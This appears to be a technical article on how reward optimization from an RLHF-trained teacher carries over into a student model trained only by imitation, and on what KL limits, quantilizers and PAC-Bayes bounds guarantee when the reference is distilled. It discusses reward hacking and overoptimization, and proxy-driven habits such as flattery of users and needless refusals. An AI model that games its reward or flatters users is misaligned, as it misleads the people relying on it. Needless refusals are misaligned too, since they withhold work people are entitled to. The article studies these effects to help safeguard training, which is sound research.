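# Inherited reward optimization in students distilled from RLHF-trained teachers

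## Reward training, distillation and the KL penalty: the background

Many chat models learn to answer partly by copying another chat model. A developer collects prompts, has an existing model answer them, and trains a new model to reproduce the answers. The existing model has usually already gone through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which its developer trained it to score well on a reward learned from human comparisons of answers. Inherited reward optimization is the part of that earlier training that the new model picks up by copying.

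Suppose a team fine-tunes a student model in this way on a teacher model's answers. It then trains the student on a reward of its own, with a penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned starting point, and measures 2 nats of drift at the end. The 2 nats cover only the second stage, because any effect of the teacher's reward training was already present in the student when the drift was zero. The team cannot tell from the measurement whether that earlier effect was negligible or larger than everything that came after.

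### From base model to chat model

A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained. It has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text, and it continues whatever text it receives. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compares how a base model and a chat model respond to the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, Meta's open model, produced George W. Bush and then continued with text about governors, executive orders and the properties of the calendar year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a chat model from the research institute Ai2, answered in two sentences and stopped.

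In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the first step after pretraining, the developer assembles prompts with answers and trains the base model to give those answers a higher probability, token by token. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model family described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), about 40 contractors supplied the human data, and the SFT set had about 13,000 training prompts.

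The next step is to train a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and outputs a score. For InstructGPT, labelers ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, which yields between 6 and 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt. Training fits the scores so that the difference between two of them equals the log odds that a labeler prefers the first answer to the second. A 1-point lead therefore predicts that a labeler will prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and a 2.2-point lead predicts 90%. Only the differences matter, because adding a constant to every score leaves these predictions unchanged.

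In the last step of RLHF, the SFT model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the SFT model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The SFT model learns from its own answers and their scores, without any human-written answers.

### Answers written by another model

Human answers are slow and costly to collect, and developers have largely replaced them with model-written ones. This is usually called distillation. The term originally meant training a student to match the teacher's full probability distribution over next tokens, but it is now commonly used more loosely for training a student on text the teacher wrote. Lambert judges that synthetic generation "has largely won" for SFT data, with some exceptions among the hardest reasoning problems. Datasets have also grown, from 52,000 examples in Stanford's Alpaca in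 2023 to about a million in the Tülu 3 SFT set. Most of the Tülu 3 data is synthetic and comes from a mix of models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, which are finished chat models that have already had preference training.

A laboratory can also train on the outputs of its own reward-trained model. For its reasoning model R1, DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning nearly to convergence, sampled answers from the resulting checkpoint, filtered them into an SFT set of about 800,000 examples, fine-tuned on it, and then started reinforcement learning again. The rewards were mostly for correct answers to reasoning problems, so human preference played a smaller part than in a chat model, but the stages followed the order at issue here, with reward training followed by imitation and then more reward training.

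In a newer variant, on-policy distillation, the student generates the text and the teacher scores each token by the probability it assigns to it. MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5 and DeepSeek V4 use a form of it with several teachers to merge specialist models into one. The method requires the teacher's probabilities, but a developer who buys answers through a commercial interface generally gets only the sampled text.

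### KL divergence

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence turns "how far has the model moved" into a number. For two distributions over answers, p and q, it is the average of log(p(y)/q(y)) over answers y that come from p:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) · log( p(y) / q(y) )

Suppose a prompt allows only two answers, A and B. Before training, the model gives each a probability of 50%; afterwards, it gives A 90% and B 10%. The KL divergence of the new model from the old one is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 ≈ 0.37 nats, where the nat is the unit for natural logarithms. The divergence of the old model from the new one, which averages over the old model's answers instead, is 0.51 nats.

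A real model has too many possible answers to sum over, so training code estimates the KL divergence from samples. The model being trained writes many answers, and the code averages each answer's log probability under that model minus its log probability under the fixed comparison model. A divergence of 2 nats for whole answers means that the trained model gives its own answers, in the geometric mean, about 7.4 times the probability that the comparison model gives them.

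That comparison model is called the reference policy ("policy" is the reinforcement learning word for a model that chooses outputs). Lambert notes that much research on RLHF concerns how best to use a "KL budget", which is how far the trained model is allowed to diverge from the reference policy.

### The penalty and the tilt

In its standard form, reward training with a KL penalty looks for the model p that maximizes

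E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( p(· | x) ‖ p_ref(· | x) )

where x is the prompt, y the answer, r the reward, p_ref the reference policy, and β a number that sets the price of each nat. The problem has an exact solution, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give as

p_β(y | x) = p_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

with Z(x) the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute p_β into the objective. It becomes β · log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence of p from p_β. The first term does not depend on p, and the second is smallest, at zero, when p equals p_β.

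This reweighting, or tilt, multiplies the odds between any two answers by the exponential of their reward difference divided by β. Every answer the reference could give remains possible, and any answer with zero probability under the reference stays at zero. In the earlier example, if A scores one point more than B and β is 0.455, the odds go from even to nine to one, which gives the 90/10 model again. Training stops there because giving A all the probability would increase the reward by another 0.10 but the penalty by another 0.15. A smaller β makes the tilt steeper. Real training only approximates this result, since the optimizer works from samples and the network may not be able to represent the exact solution.

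The formula can also be solved for the reward. Given a model and its reference, one can calculate a reward that would account for the difference between them, up to a constant for each prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) defines a model's implicit reward as β · log(p/p_ref) and builds a training method on it that needs no separate reward model.

### Best-of-n

A developer can get higher reward without training by using best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the reference and keeps the one with the highest score. The well-known formula for its KL divergence from the reference is log n − (n − 1)/n.

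We can rank all answers by reward and give each a position u between 0 and 1, so that a single draw is uniform on that interval. The best of n draws is the largest of n uniform numbers, which has density n·u^(n−1). Its KL divergence from a single draw is the average of log(n·u^(n−1)) under that density, which equals log n − (n − 1)/n. This result is exact for a continuum of answers, where no two draws coincide and no two rewards tie.

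The formula is an upper bound for language models because their outputs are discrete. Beirami and colleagues prove this, though earlier work had commonly treated the formula as an equality. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) also lists it as a bound. How loose the bound is depends on how often the n draws repeat the same answer. If no single answer has probability above δ, the formula overestimates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. This error is usually negligible for paragraph-long answers but can be large for short ones. With two equally likely answers, for example, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

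By this formula, the 2 nats in the opening example correspond to n = 19, a model that shows its user the best of 19 attempts each time. Beirami and colleagues prove that such a policy beats a single draw from the reference at most n/(n + 1) of the time, which is 95% here. The comparison with reinforcement learning is loose, because RL typically diverges much further from the reference than best-of-n does, and 2 nats may not produce the same gain under both methods.

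Best-of-n answers can also be used as training data. Meta fine-tuned Llama 2 on them, and several later methods train a model to imitate the best-of-n policy directly, so that a single sample approximates the best of n. The reward model affects such a student only through the selection of its training answers.

### What the reward stands for

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The proxy reward is the learned score that training increases. The gold reward is the quality that score is meant to track or, in experiments, a stronger stand-in for that quality than the proxy.

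*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI study of summaries of Reddit posts, found an early gap between the two. Labelers made small edits that improved a summary, and the researchers checked how often the reward model scored the improved version higher. When the edit made the summary shorter, the larger reward model did so 62.6% of the time, while human evaluators preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, which showed that the reward model was biased toward longer summaries. When the researchers trained harder against an earlier version of that reward model, labelers found that the summaries first improved and then got worse, a stage known as overoptimization. Lambert lists other habits that chat models pick up from a proxy, namely stock phrases, hedging, flattery of the user and needless refusals.

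### Why the SFT model became the reference

The KL penalty was introduced to language model training partly to guard against this. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) penalized divergence from the language model with which training began. The penalty was meant to keep outputs varied, keep the model within the range where the reward was valid, and, for tasks where people judged only style, keep the text coherent and on topic. *Learning to summarize* instead penalized divergence from a supervised model fine-tuned on summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts, both to keep outputs varied and to keep them similar to those on which the reward model had trained. InstructGPT likewise penalized divergence from its SFT model, applying the penalty at every token.

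The SFT model was a sensible reference for those pipelines. Reinforcement learning starts from it, so the divergence begins at zero. Most of InstructGPT's comparison data also came from supervised models, so the reward model's scores are most trustworthy for outputs close to theirs. Keeping the divergence small also preserves the abilities the reference already has. Finally, the reference was trained on answers written by people, so the reward had almost no influence on it. It had some influence because OpenAI chose the final SFT checkpoint by its reward-model score on validation prompts, and trained for 16 epochs although the ordinary validation loss showed overfitting after one. Choosing among checkpoints is weak selection compared with reinforcement learning, but it means that even the classic reference was not wholly independent of the reward.

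The instruction-tuned model is now often trained on answers from a model that someone else trained with RLHF. As of September 2026, Lambert still describes the instruction-tuned model as the most common reference for the KL penalty, with an earlier reinforcement learning checkpoint as the alternative.

Whether that matters depends on three claims, which are not equally well supported. The first is that KL limits are relative to the reference, which is true by definition. In the two-answer example, the 90/10 model is 0.37 nats from an even reference, but it would be only 0.04 nats from a reference that already favoured A by 80 to 20.

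A distilled model used as a reference is already tilted toward the teacher's reward. If the teacher reached the ideal solution of its reward training and the student copied it perfectly, the student's distribution would be the teacher's original reference reweighted by exp(r/β), even though the student's developer used only supervised learning. In practice, neither the teacher's training nor the student's copying is perfect, so experiments are needed to determine how much of the tilt survives.

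The old tilt may also point the same way as the new one, though this is the least certain of the three. It is plausible when two reward models learn from similar human comparisons, since both could come to favour length or flattery, and likely when one laboratory reuses its own reward. But if the new reward penalizes what the old one favoured, part of the 2 nats would go toward undoing the teacher's tilt.

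## What a KL limit guarantees and what it assumes about the reference model

The practice of measuring reward training in nats comes mainly from experiments at OpenAI by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They wanted to plot true quality against the amount of optimization, but this would have required too many human judgments, so they used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT in place of humans. Its scores, called the gold reward, were treated as correct by definition. This gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, optimized a policy against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model.

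Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that gold reward followed

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

where α and β depend on the proxy and its training data. Both curves rise, peak and fall. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their curves peaked later and higher. The best-of-n law also passed a real test. The researchers had settled on its form from data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The reinforcement learning law is shakier at small divergences, because its slope at d = 0 is infinite.

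Gao and colleagues warn against using KL to compare different methods, because reinforcement learning reaches a much higher KL than best-of-n for the same gain or loss in gold reward. A model can also change in ways unrelated to the reward, which increases KL without any optimization, and a small, targeted change can alter behavior a great deal while adding very few nats.

They also varied the KL penalty. Gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping earlier. At a given divergence, the penalty increased the proxy reward without measurably improving the gold reward. They note that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds generally, the penalty enforces a KL budget but provides no other protection.

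Every starting policy in these experiments had gone through two epochs of supervised fine-tuning on human-written InstructGPT demonstrations. The researchers shifted each reward so that the starting policy averaged zero, which makes R(0) = 0 by definition. The curves therefore show only the change in reward from the starting policy. A starting policy already optimized past the peak of an earlier proxy would also score zero at d = 0.

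The same hump appears without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using direct preference optimization (DPO) and two related methods at seven penalty strengths. They used GPT-4's preference for the model's summary over the dataset's as the gold reward. The reinforcement learning law fit their results with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d, the square root of KL, fit about as well as the law. Their data therefore support a hump in d more than they support the law's logarithm.

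### How much K nats can gain

These laws are curves fitted to data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives the square root from a simple model of selection and adds a second limit that comes from the amount of preference data.

In their model, each possible answer has a gold reward that is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each answer admissible with probability p. A dataset records which answer is better in each of M pairs, and whoever chose the pairs knew neither the rewards nor the prompt. The reference policy picks an admissible answer without any information about the rewards, a property that Aouad and colleagues call reward-blind, so its expected reward is μ. The trained policy picks an answer after seeing the comparisons, and its average KL divergence from the reference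 is at most K. If Δ is its expected gold reward minus μ, then

Δ ≤ σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

A KL divergence of two nats therefore allows a gain of at most 2σ, regardless of the amount of data. With 300,000 comparisons and, for example, p = 0.01, the logarithm is 8.7, and no policy can gain more than 4.2σ, however far it diverges from the reference model. Past that point, more divergence cannot raise the limit and risks overoptimization, so the paper recommends a KL budget that grows like log(pM). It also constructs datasets and policies whose gains come within a factor of √2 of the limit when K and M are large. The upper bound is the same for noisy labels.

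The proof handles the two limits separately, beginning with K. Let P be the joint distribution of all the variables in the model (the rewards, the pairs, the labels, the admissible answers and the chosen answer J) when the trained policy chooses J, and let P₀ be the corresponding distribution when the reference chooses J. P and P₀ differ only in how J is chosen, so by the chain rule KL(P ‖ P₀) equals the average KL divergence between the two policies, which is at most K.

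Under P₀ the choice of J is independent of the rewards. The reward R_J of the chosen answer then has the same normal distribution as any other answer's, and for every t > 0

E₀[ exp( t · (R_J − μ) ) ] ≤ exp( t²σ²/2 )

The inequality sign covers prompts with no admissible answer, for which the model assigns the reward μ. Next comes a general fact, the entropy inequality: for any function f, the average of f under P is at most KL(P ‖ P₀) + log E₀[exp(f)]. Putting f = t · (R_J − μ) gives tΔ ≤ K + t²σ²/2, or

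Δ ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The proof of the limit from data uses the fact that M pairs contain at most 2M different answers. The comparisons give no information about any other answer, so its expected reward remains μ and choosing it gains nothing. At best, the trained policy picks the best admissible answer in the pairs. Let Z be the amount by which that answer's reward exceeds μ, or zero if it does not. Then exp(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(t · (R_i − μ)) over the admissible answers in the pairs. There are at most 2pM of these on average, so the expected value of exp(tZ) is at most (1 + 2pM) · exp(t²σ²/2). By Jensen's inequality, tΔ ≤ log(1 + 2pM) + t²σ²/2, and minimizing over t as before completes the proof.

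Aouad and colleagues tested how the best achievable gold reward depends on M, the number of labeled pairs. A 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model supplied the gold reward and labeled up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts. Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters served as proxies. For each of ten dataset sizes, the researchers found the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, or about 8 nats of KL divergence. With the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. A line in log M fit nearly as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when simulated noise flipped about a third of the labels. With noiseless labels, √(log M) had a clearer advantage over log M for the two larger proxies. The √(log M) line explained more than 94% of the variation in all ten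 experimental settings.

This is good evidence that preference data has steeply diminishing returns. It is weaker evidence for the model behind the formula, because gold rewards were visibly skewed on the four prompts they examined, and because they selected or reweighted samples from a fixed model instead of training a policy. The fixed model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, was itself a finished chat model, and they measured every gain from its average reward, so the experiment cannot show whether the reference was reward-blind.

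### Where the proof needs a reward-blind reference

The limit from K assumes that J and the rewards are independent under P₀. This assumption fails for a student that has copied some of its teacher's tilt toward a proxy reward. Unless the proxy is unrelated to the gold reward, the student's choice of answer carries information about the gold reward, and its expected reward is no longer μ.

The simplest counterexample is a student with no reward training of its own. Its K is zero, so the formula allows no gain over μ, but the student may already be well above μ because of its teacher.

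A short calculation, which goes beyond the published theorem, shows how large the discrepancy can be. Suppose the reference is an ideal tilt of a reward-blind policy toward the gold reward, at a divergence of K₀ nats, and that many answers are admissible. Tilting a normal distribution by exp(λR) moves its mean by λσ², leaves its width unchanged, and costs λ²σ²/2 nats, so the reference's expected reward is μ + σ√(2K₀). Carrying this extra term through the proof gives

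Δ ≤ σ√(2K₀) + σ√(2K)

With K₀ = 2 and K = 2, the policy may be 4σ above μ, whereas the original formula allows 2σ. A real teacher optimizes a proxy, so the shift in gold reward would be smaller and could be negative if the teacher was overoptimized.

If Δ is the gain over the reference's average reward, the K half of the proof still works for any reference under which gold rewards have tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Replacing f by its negative gives the same limit on losses. Training that moves the policy a KL divergence of two nats from the reference can therefore move the expected gold reward by at most 2σ in either direction from the reference's average.

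The limit from data also changes. The teacher's reward model was trained on M₀ comparisons, and the reference passes on information about answers that never appeared in the student's M pairs. In this model, the count should therefore be M + M₀. With p = 0.01, a developer who collects 600 comparisons and counts only those would compute a ceiling of 2.3σ. If the teacher's reward model had used 300,000, the ceiling would be 4.2σ.

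A reference model can already reflect the reward without being distilled from a teacher. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the reference in DPO-style training has usually had supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers. When both answers in each pair are drawn from one model, choosing the one labelers prefer gives a distribution within log 2 − 1/2 ≈ 0.19 nats of KL divergence from that model. Resetting the reference to the current model during training has a stronger effect. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) shows that k stages at penalty β have the same ideal solution as one run at β/k, although the resets gave a higher true reward in its experiments.

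### Rare flaws

A developer may worry less about average quality than about a rare kind of bad answer becoming common. The entropy inequality gives a limit here as well. Let ε be the probability of the flaw under the reference, and let f be log(1/ε) on flawed answers and zero on all others. The average of exp(f) under the reference is (1 − ε) + ε · (1/ε), which is less than 2, so after training

probability of the flaw ≤ (K + log 2) / log(1/ε)

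With K = 2, the KL limit keeps a flaw's rate below about 19% if the flaw appears in one in a million of the reference model's answers, and below about 58% if it appears in one in a hundred.

These limits are close to the highest flaw rates a policy can reach. Sorting answers into flawed and sound cannot increase the KL divergence, a step that *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) uses in a related model of selection. Solving for the largest flaw rate whose divergence from ε is 2 nats gives 18% and 58%. A policy can reach these rates by multiplying the probability of every flawed answer by the same factor and scaling down the rest.

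The derivation does not depend on where the reference came from, so it holds for a distilled student. Distillation can, however, change ε, the probability of a flaw under the reference. If the teacher's proxy rewarded a flaw and raised its probability from one in a million to one in a hundred, a developer whose student inherits that rate starts with a weaker limit. The recorded KL at the start of the student's own training is zero at either rate.

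Rare flaws make ε hard to measure directly. When n sampled answers contain no flaw, the 95% upper confidence limit on ε is about 3/n. The 58% figure therefore requires about 300 clean answers, and the 19% figure requires about three million. A developer who cannot check that many has to assume that the reference would never produce certain flaws. That assumption is easier to defend when people wrote the reference's training answers.

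Imitation can weaken the guarantee even when the imitated policy is trustworthy. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) compares a KL limit measured from a trusted demonstrator with one measured from a Bayesian imitator trained on the demonstrator's behavior. The imitator gives some probability to actions it cannot yet rule out, including some the demonstrator would never take, and a policy can exploit those actions with little increase in KL. The paper proposes a "pessimistic" imitator that keeps its probabilities low wherever plausible models of the demonstrator disagree. With suitable settings, a KL limit measured from this imitator guarantees at least as much as one measured from the demonstrator. However, there may be no policy close to such an imitator, and the system has to ask a person for help.

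### Quantilizers

Some methods keep rare flaws much rarer at the same KL divergence. One is the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in work that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute announced in *New paper* (2015). A quantilizer ranks the actions of a base distribution by their proxy reward, then samples from the top fraction q in proportion to their base probabilities. With q = 0.1, it samples only from the best-scoring tenth of the base distribution.

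A quantilizer only discards actions and rescales the probabilities of the rest, so it takes any action at most 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. It therefore multiplies the expected value of any nonnegative cost by at most 1/q, even if nobody has written that cost down. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) assumes that the base distribution, human demonstrations, incurs an average unstated cost of at most k. The quantilizer's expected true performance is then at least its expected proxy reward minus k/q. Taylor also proved that when nothing more is known about the cost, no other strategy confined to the demonstrated actions has a better guarantee.

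A quantilizer's KL divergence from its base distribution is log(1/q), ignoring ties, so at 2 nats q is 0.135 and a flaw can become at most 1/q = 7.4 times as common. Best-of-n has a similar limit, since the selected answer can have a flaw only if at least one of the n draws has it. A KL limit alone restricts only the average log ratio, so a policy can use all the allowed divergence to make a single flaw more common. The table gives the largest possible flaw rate in each case at about 2 nats.

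| Method | Flaw rate of one in a million under the reference | Flaw rate of one in a hundred under the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, q = 0.135 | 0.0007% | 7.4% |
| Best of 19 | 0.002% | 17% |
| Any policy within 2 nats | 18% | 58% |

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated games with deliberately incomplete proxies, using human play as the base distribution. The quantilizers earned more true reward than agents that maximized the proxy in all three games, but a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation of the human players in only one, a hopping robot game with q = 0.01. The guarantee applies only to the ideal quantilizer, and the learned ones only approximate it.

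Using a teacher's answers as the base distribution leaves the factor 1/q unchanged but can increase k. Suppose k, the average unstated cost per answer, is 0.01 for human writers and 0.05 for a teacher that has exploited its proxy. With q = 0.1, the guaranteed ceiling on cost rises from 0.1 to 0.5. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, includes the question "Where do 'trusted' distributions come from?" as an objection to quantilizers in general.

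### PAC-Bayes bounds and reused data

PAC-Bayes theory limits how much worse a learned model can do on new data than on the sample that measured it. It works with distributions over models: a prior P and a posterior Q, which the learner chooses after seeing the sample. With probability at least 1 − δ over samples of m examples, every Q satisfies

kl( measured error ‖ true error ) ≤ ( KL(Q ‖ P) + log(2√m/δ) ) / m

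where kl is the divergence between two yes/no distributions with those error rates. Staying close to the prior therefore gives a tighter guarantee, and the reference policy is an obvious candidate for the prior. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) links P to the existing policy that a learner wants to improve and Q to the learned one. The two uses of KL are related but unequal. KL(Q ‖ P) compares distributions over models, and the divergence between the answers those models give can be far smaller, so a low recorded KL does not by itself make the bound tight.

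The theorem requires a prior that is independent of the sample. In the RLHF version in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), the prior must be independent of the evaluation prompts and the answers sampled for them. The prior may still depend on other data. One can split a dataset, train the prior on one part and evaluate the bound on the rest, as *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) and, for policies, *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2022) describe. *On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (2020) gives a case in which even the best prior chosen without data yields a vacuous bound, while a data-dependent prior does not. In reinforcement learning, the other data can come from earlier tasks, as *PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (2025) notes.

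The prior therefore does not need to be reward-blind. A distilled student is a valid prior if the comparisons and prompts that shaped its teacher do not overlap with the sample used in the bound, and it may be a better prior than a reward-blind model. The no-overlap condition fails when a developer reuses the same preference data, for instance by evaluating the student on comparisons already used to train the teacher's reward model.

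An artificial example shows how reusing the sample in the prior can invalidate the bound. Suppose a model has memorized 10,000 comparisons whose labels are coin flips, and δ = 0.05. Its measured error is zero, but its true error on new comparisons is 50%. If the prior P was fixed before the coins were flipped, the model's KL divergence from P is on average at least 10,000 · log 2 ≈ 6,931 nats, and the formula allows a true error of about 50%. If the memorizing model itself serves as the prior, the KL term is zero and the formula puts the true error below 0.1%, which is wrong because the prior already contained the sample.

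Distillation would pass on much less information about the sample than full memorization, but the ordinary bound has no term for that amount. Extensions exist for priors that depend only weakly on the sample. *Data-dependent PAC-Bayes priors via differential privacy* (2018) proves one for priors chosen by a procedure that limits the influence of each data point, and *PAC-Bayes Analysis Beyond the Usual Bounds* (2020) reviews others. A developer who buys answers from a commercial model has no assurance that its training met such a condition.

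Even a valid PAC-Bayes bound covers only sampling error. If labelers favor long answers in both the original sample and fresh comparisons from the same source, a student that writes long answers will do equally well on both, and the bound will hold.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) presents limiting drift from a "trusted reference distribution" as a central defense. These theorems limit how much later training can add to a distilled reference's existing flaws, provided the reference meets their assumptions. Trust in the reference has to come from measuring those flaws or from knowing what the teacher was trained to maximize.

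## How a teacher's reward training passes into a student trained only by imitation

Supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's answers minimizes the average of −log p(y | x), where p is the student, x a prompt and y an answer from the teacher q. With unlimited samples, this average splits into two terms for each prompt:

E_q[ −log p(y | x) ] = H( q(· | x) ) + KL( q(· | x) ‖ p(· | x) )

The first term, H, is the entropy of the teacher's answers, which the student cannot change. The second term reaches its minimum of zero when p equals q, so a student with enough data and capacity reproduces the teacher's whole distribution over answers. If the teacher is the ideal tilt of its own reference policy, p_ref · exp(r/β) / Z, the student learns that same tilted distribution, although its training code never computes the reward r.

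In the earlier two-answer example, where A scores one point more than B and β is 0.455, about 90% of the teacher's answers are A. A student that matches this frequency gives A the same probability.

The reward also affects each training step. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, study training in which each sampled answer counts in proportion to its reward. They show that the average update is a gradient step toward the reward-weighted distribution. Putting exp(r/β) in place of their reward gives an identity for an ideal teacher:

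E_q[ ∇ log p(y | x) ] = E_ref[ ( exp(r/β) / Z ) · ∇ log p(y | x) ]

The left side is the average SFT update on the teacher's answers. The right side is the average update on answers from the teacher's reference, with each answer's update weighted by its exponentiated reward. If the student starts at the teacher's reference, its first step is the same step reinforcement learning would take to increase the average of exp(r/β)/Z. The two methods separate after that, because imitation stops once the student matches the teacher, while reinforcement learning would keep increasing that average.

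### Finite data and limited capacity

Using a finite random sample adds noise to the tilt but does not bias it, because the teacher's habits appear in the sample at their true rates on average. If half of a teacher's answers open with a compliment, 10,000 answers are enough to estimate that rate to within about half a percentage point. But an SFT set often has only one answer per prompt, which gives very little information about how strongly the teacher prefers one answer to another on that prompt. Broad habits should therefore transfer more reliably than preferences tied to single prompts. Stopping training early weakens both, because it leaves the student closer to its base model.

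Limited capacity is more selective. Suppose the student can change its base model p₀ only by reweighting answers according to a few features φ, such as length and the number of hedges:

p_θ(y) ∝ p₀(y) · exp( θ · φ(y) )

Setting the derivative of KL(q ‖ p_θ) to zero shows that the best such student has exactly the teacher's average length and average number of hedges, even if it cannot match the teacher's accuracy. Its total shift from the base model is smaller than the teacher's:

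KL( p_θ ‖ p₀ ) = KL( q ‖ p₀ ) − KL( q ‖ p_θ )

The last term is the part of the teacher's shift that the student did not copy. Real networks are far more flexible than this, but the calculation shows how a small student could lose most of the tilt while keeping all of its shallowest parts.

A weak student may also extend a teacher's habit to questions where the teacher rarely shows it. Suppose a teacher hedges in 90% of its answers to controversial questions and 10% of its answers to factual ones. A student that is trained on equal numbers of each and cannot tell them apart will hedge in half of its answers to both.

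Errors can also build up over long answers. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) relates SFT to behaviour cloning in traditional reinforcement learning, where a learner copies an expert's actions and small mistakes can compound. During training, the student predicts each token from the teacher's preceding text. In use, it continues its own text, which may drift away from anything in the training set. This drift makes the copy less faithful, but there is no general reason for it to go against the teacher's reward.

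### Prompts, temperature and filters

SFT fits the student to the teacher only on the prompts in the dataset. If a teacher's reward training changed its medical answers and the dataset contains no medical questions, the student can acquire the change only by generalizing from other topics. Partial coverage should therefore weaken the tilt overall, though least when the developer's prompts resemble those used in the teacher's reward training.

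Low sampling temperature usually does the opposite. Sampling at temperature T raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales. Applied to whole answers from an ideal teacher, this gives

q_T(y | x) ∝ p_ref(y | x)^(1/T) · exp( r(x, y) / (βT) )

At T = 0.5 the reward counts double. The 90/10 teacher writes A 98.8% of the time, and its student ends up 0.63 nats from the even reference instead of 0.37. (Real systems apply temperature token by token, which only approximates this formula.)

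Low temperature also sharpens the reference's preferences, so it strengthens a reward-driven habit if that habit has become the teacher's most likely answer and suppresses it otherwise. If the reference gave A a probability of only 5%, the same reward would raise it to 32%. Sampling at T = 0.5 would then cut A to 18% of the training answers, because B would still be the teacher's most likely answer.

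Many developers also filter the teacher's answers with a judge or a reward model. In the notation of *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025), training on the surviving answers fits the model to the sampling distribution multiplied by the filter's reward. The paper includes the case where another language model wrote the answers. Keeping only the best tenth of the answers, as a quantilizer would, gives the training distribution a KL divergence of log 10, or about 2.3 nats, from the teacher's distribution. According to *Agent Q* (2024), a paper on training web agents, this kind of fine-tuning has no explicit penalty on divergence, so only the number of training rounds limits it.

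Filtering the teacher's answers can reduce or increase the bias passed to the student, depending on the judge. Suppose 5% of the teacher's answers have a flaw that its reward encouraged. A judge that passes 90% of sound answers and 10% of flawed ones reduces the flawed share to 0.6% of the training set. A judge that shares the teacher's bias, passing 90% of flawed answers and 50% of sound ones, increases that share to 8.7%.

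### Selection by data

A model can pick up a preference from its training data even when no model in the chain has had reward training. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) starts from image generators such as Midjourney, which offers four pictures for each prompt and lets the user enlarge a favourite. The enlarged pictures go into public datasets, and developers may train later models on them.

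In their model of this loop, a user sees K samples from the current generator and picks one with probability proportional to exp(r), the same rule that RLHF assumes for human comparisons. The next generator trains only on the picks, by maximum likelihood. As K grows, the effect of one round approaches multiplying the generator's distribution by exp(r) and rescaling it. After t rounds, this gives the ideal RLHF solution with the first generator as the reference model and a KL penalty weight of β = 1/t, although no training step used the reward function.

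In the two-answer example, where the answers start at even odds and A scores one point higher, one round raises A's probability to 62% when K is 2 and to 73% when K is very large. With large K, a second round raises it to 88%, close to the teacher's 90%.

Ferbach and colleagues also prove that for any K of at least 2, each round raises the average of exp(r) by at least

(K − 1)/K · Var[ exp(r) ] / exp(r*)

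where r* is the highest reward the first generator can reach. The average keeps rising until every sample has the same reward. At that point the generator has lost all variety except among its highest-scoring outputs.

These proofs assume that each new generator fits the picks exactly, which requires unlimited samples and capacity, and that all users share one reward that never changes. They also assume that the reward has an upper limit and that the first generator gives some probability to outputs with rewards near that limit. A real distillation run is a single round with an imperfect fit, so the proofs support the direction of the effect better than its size.

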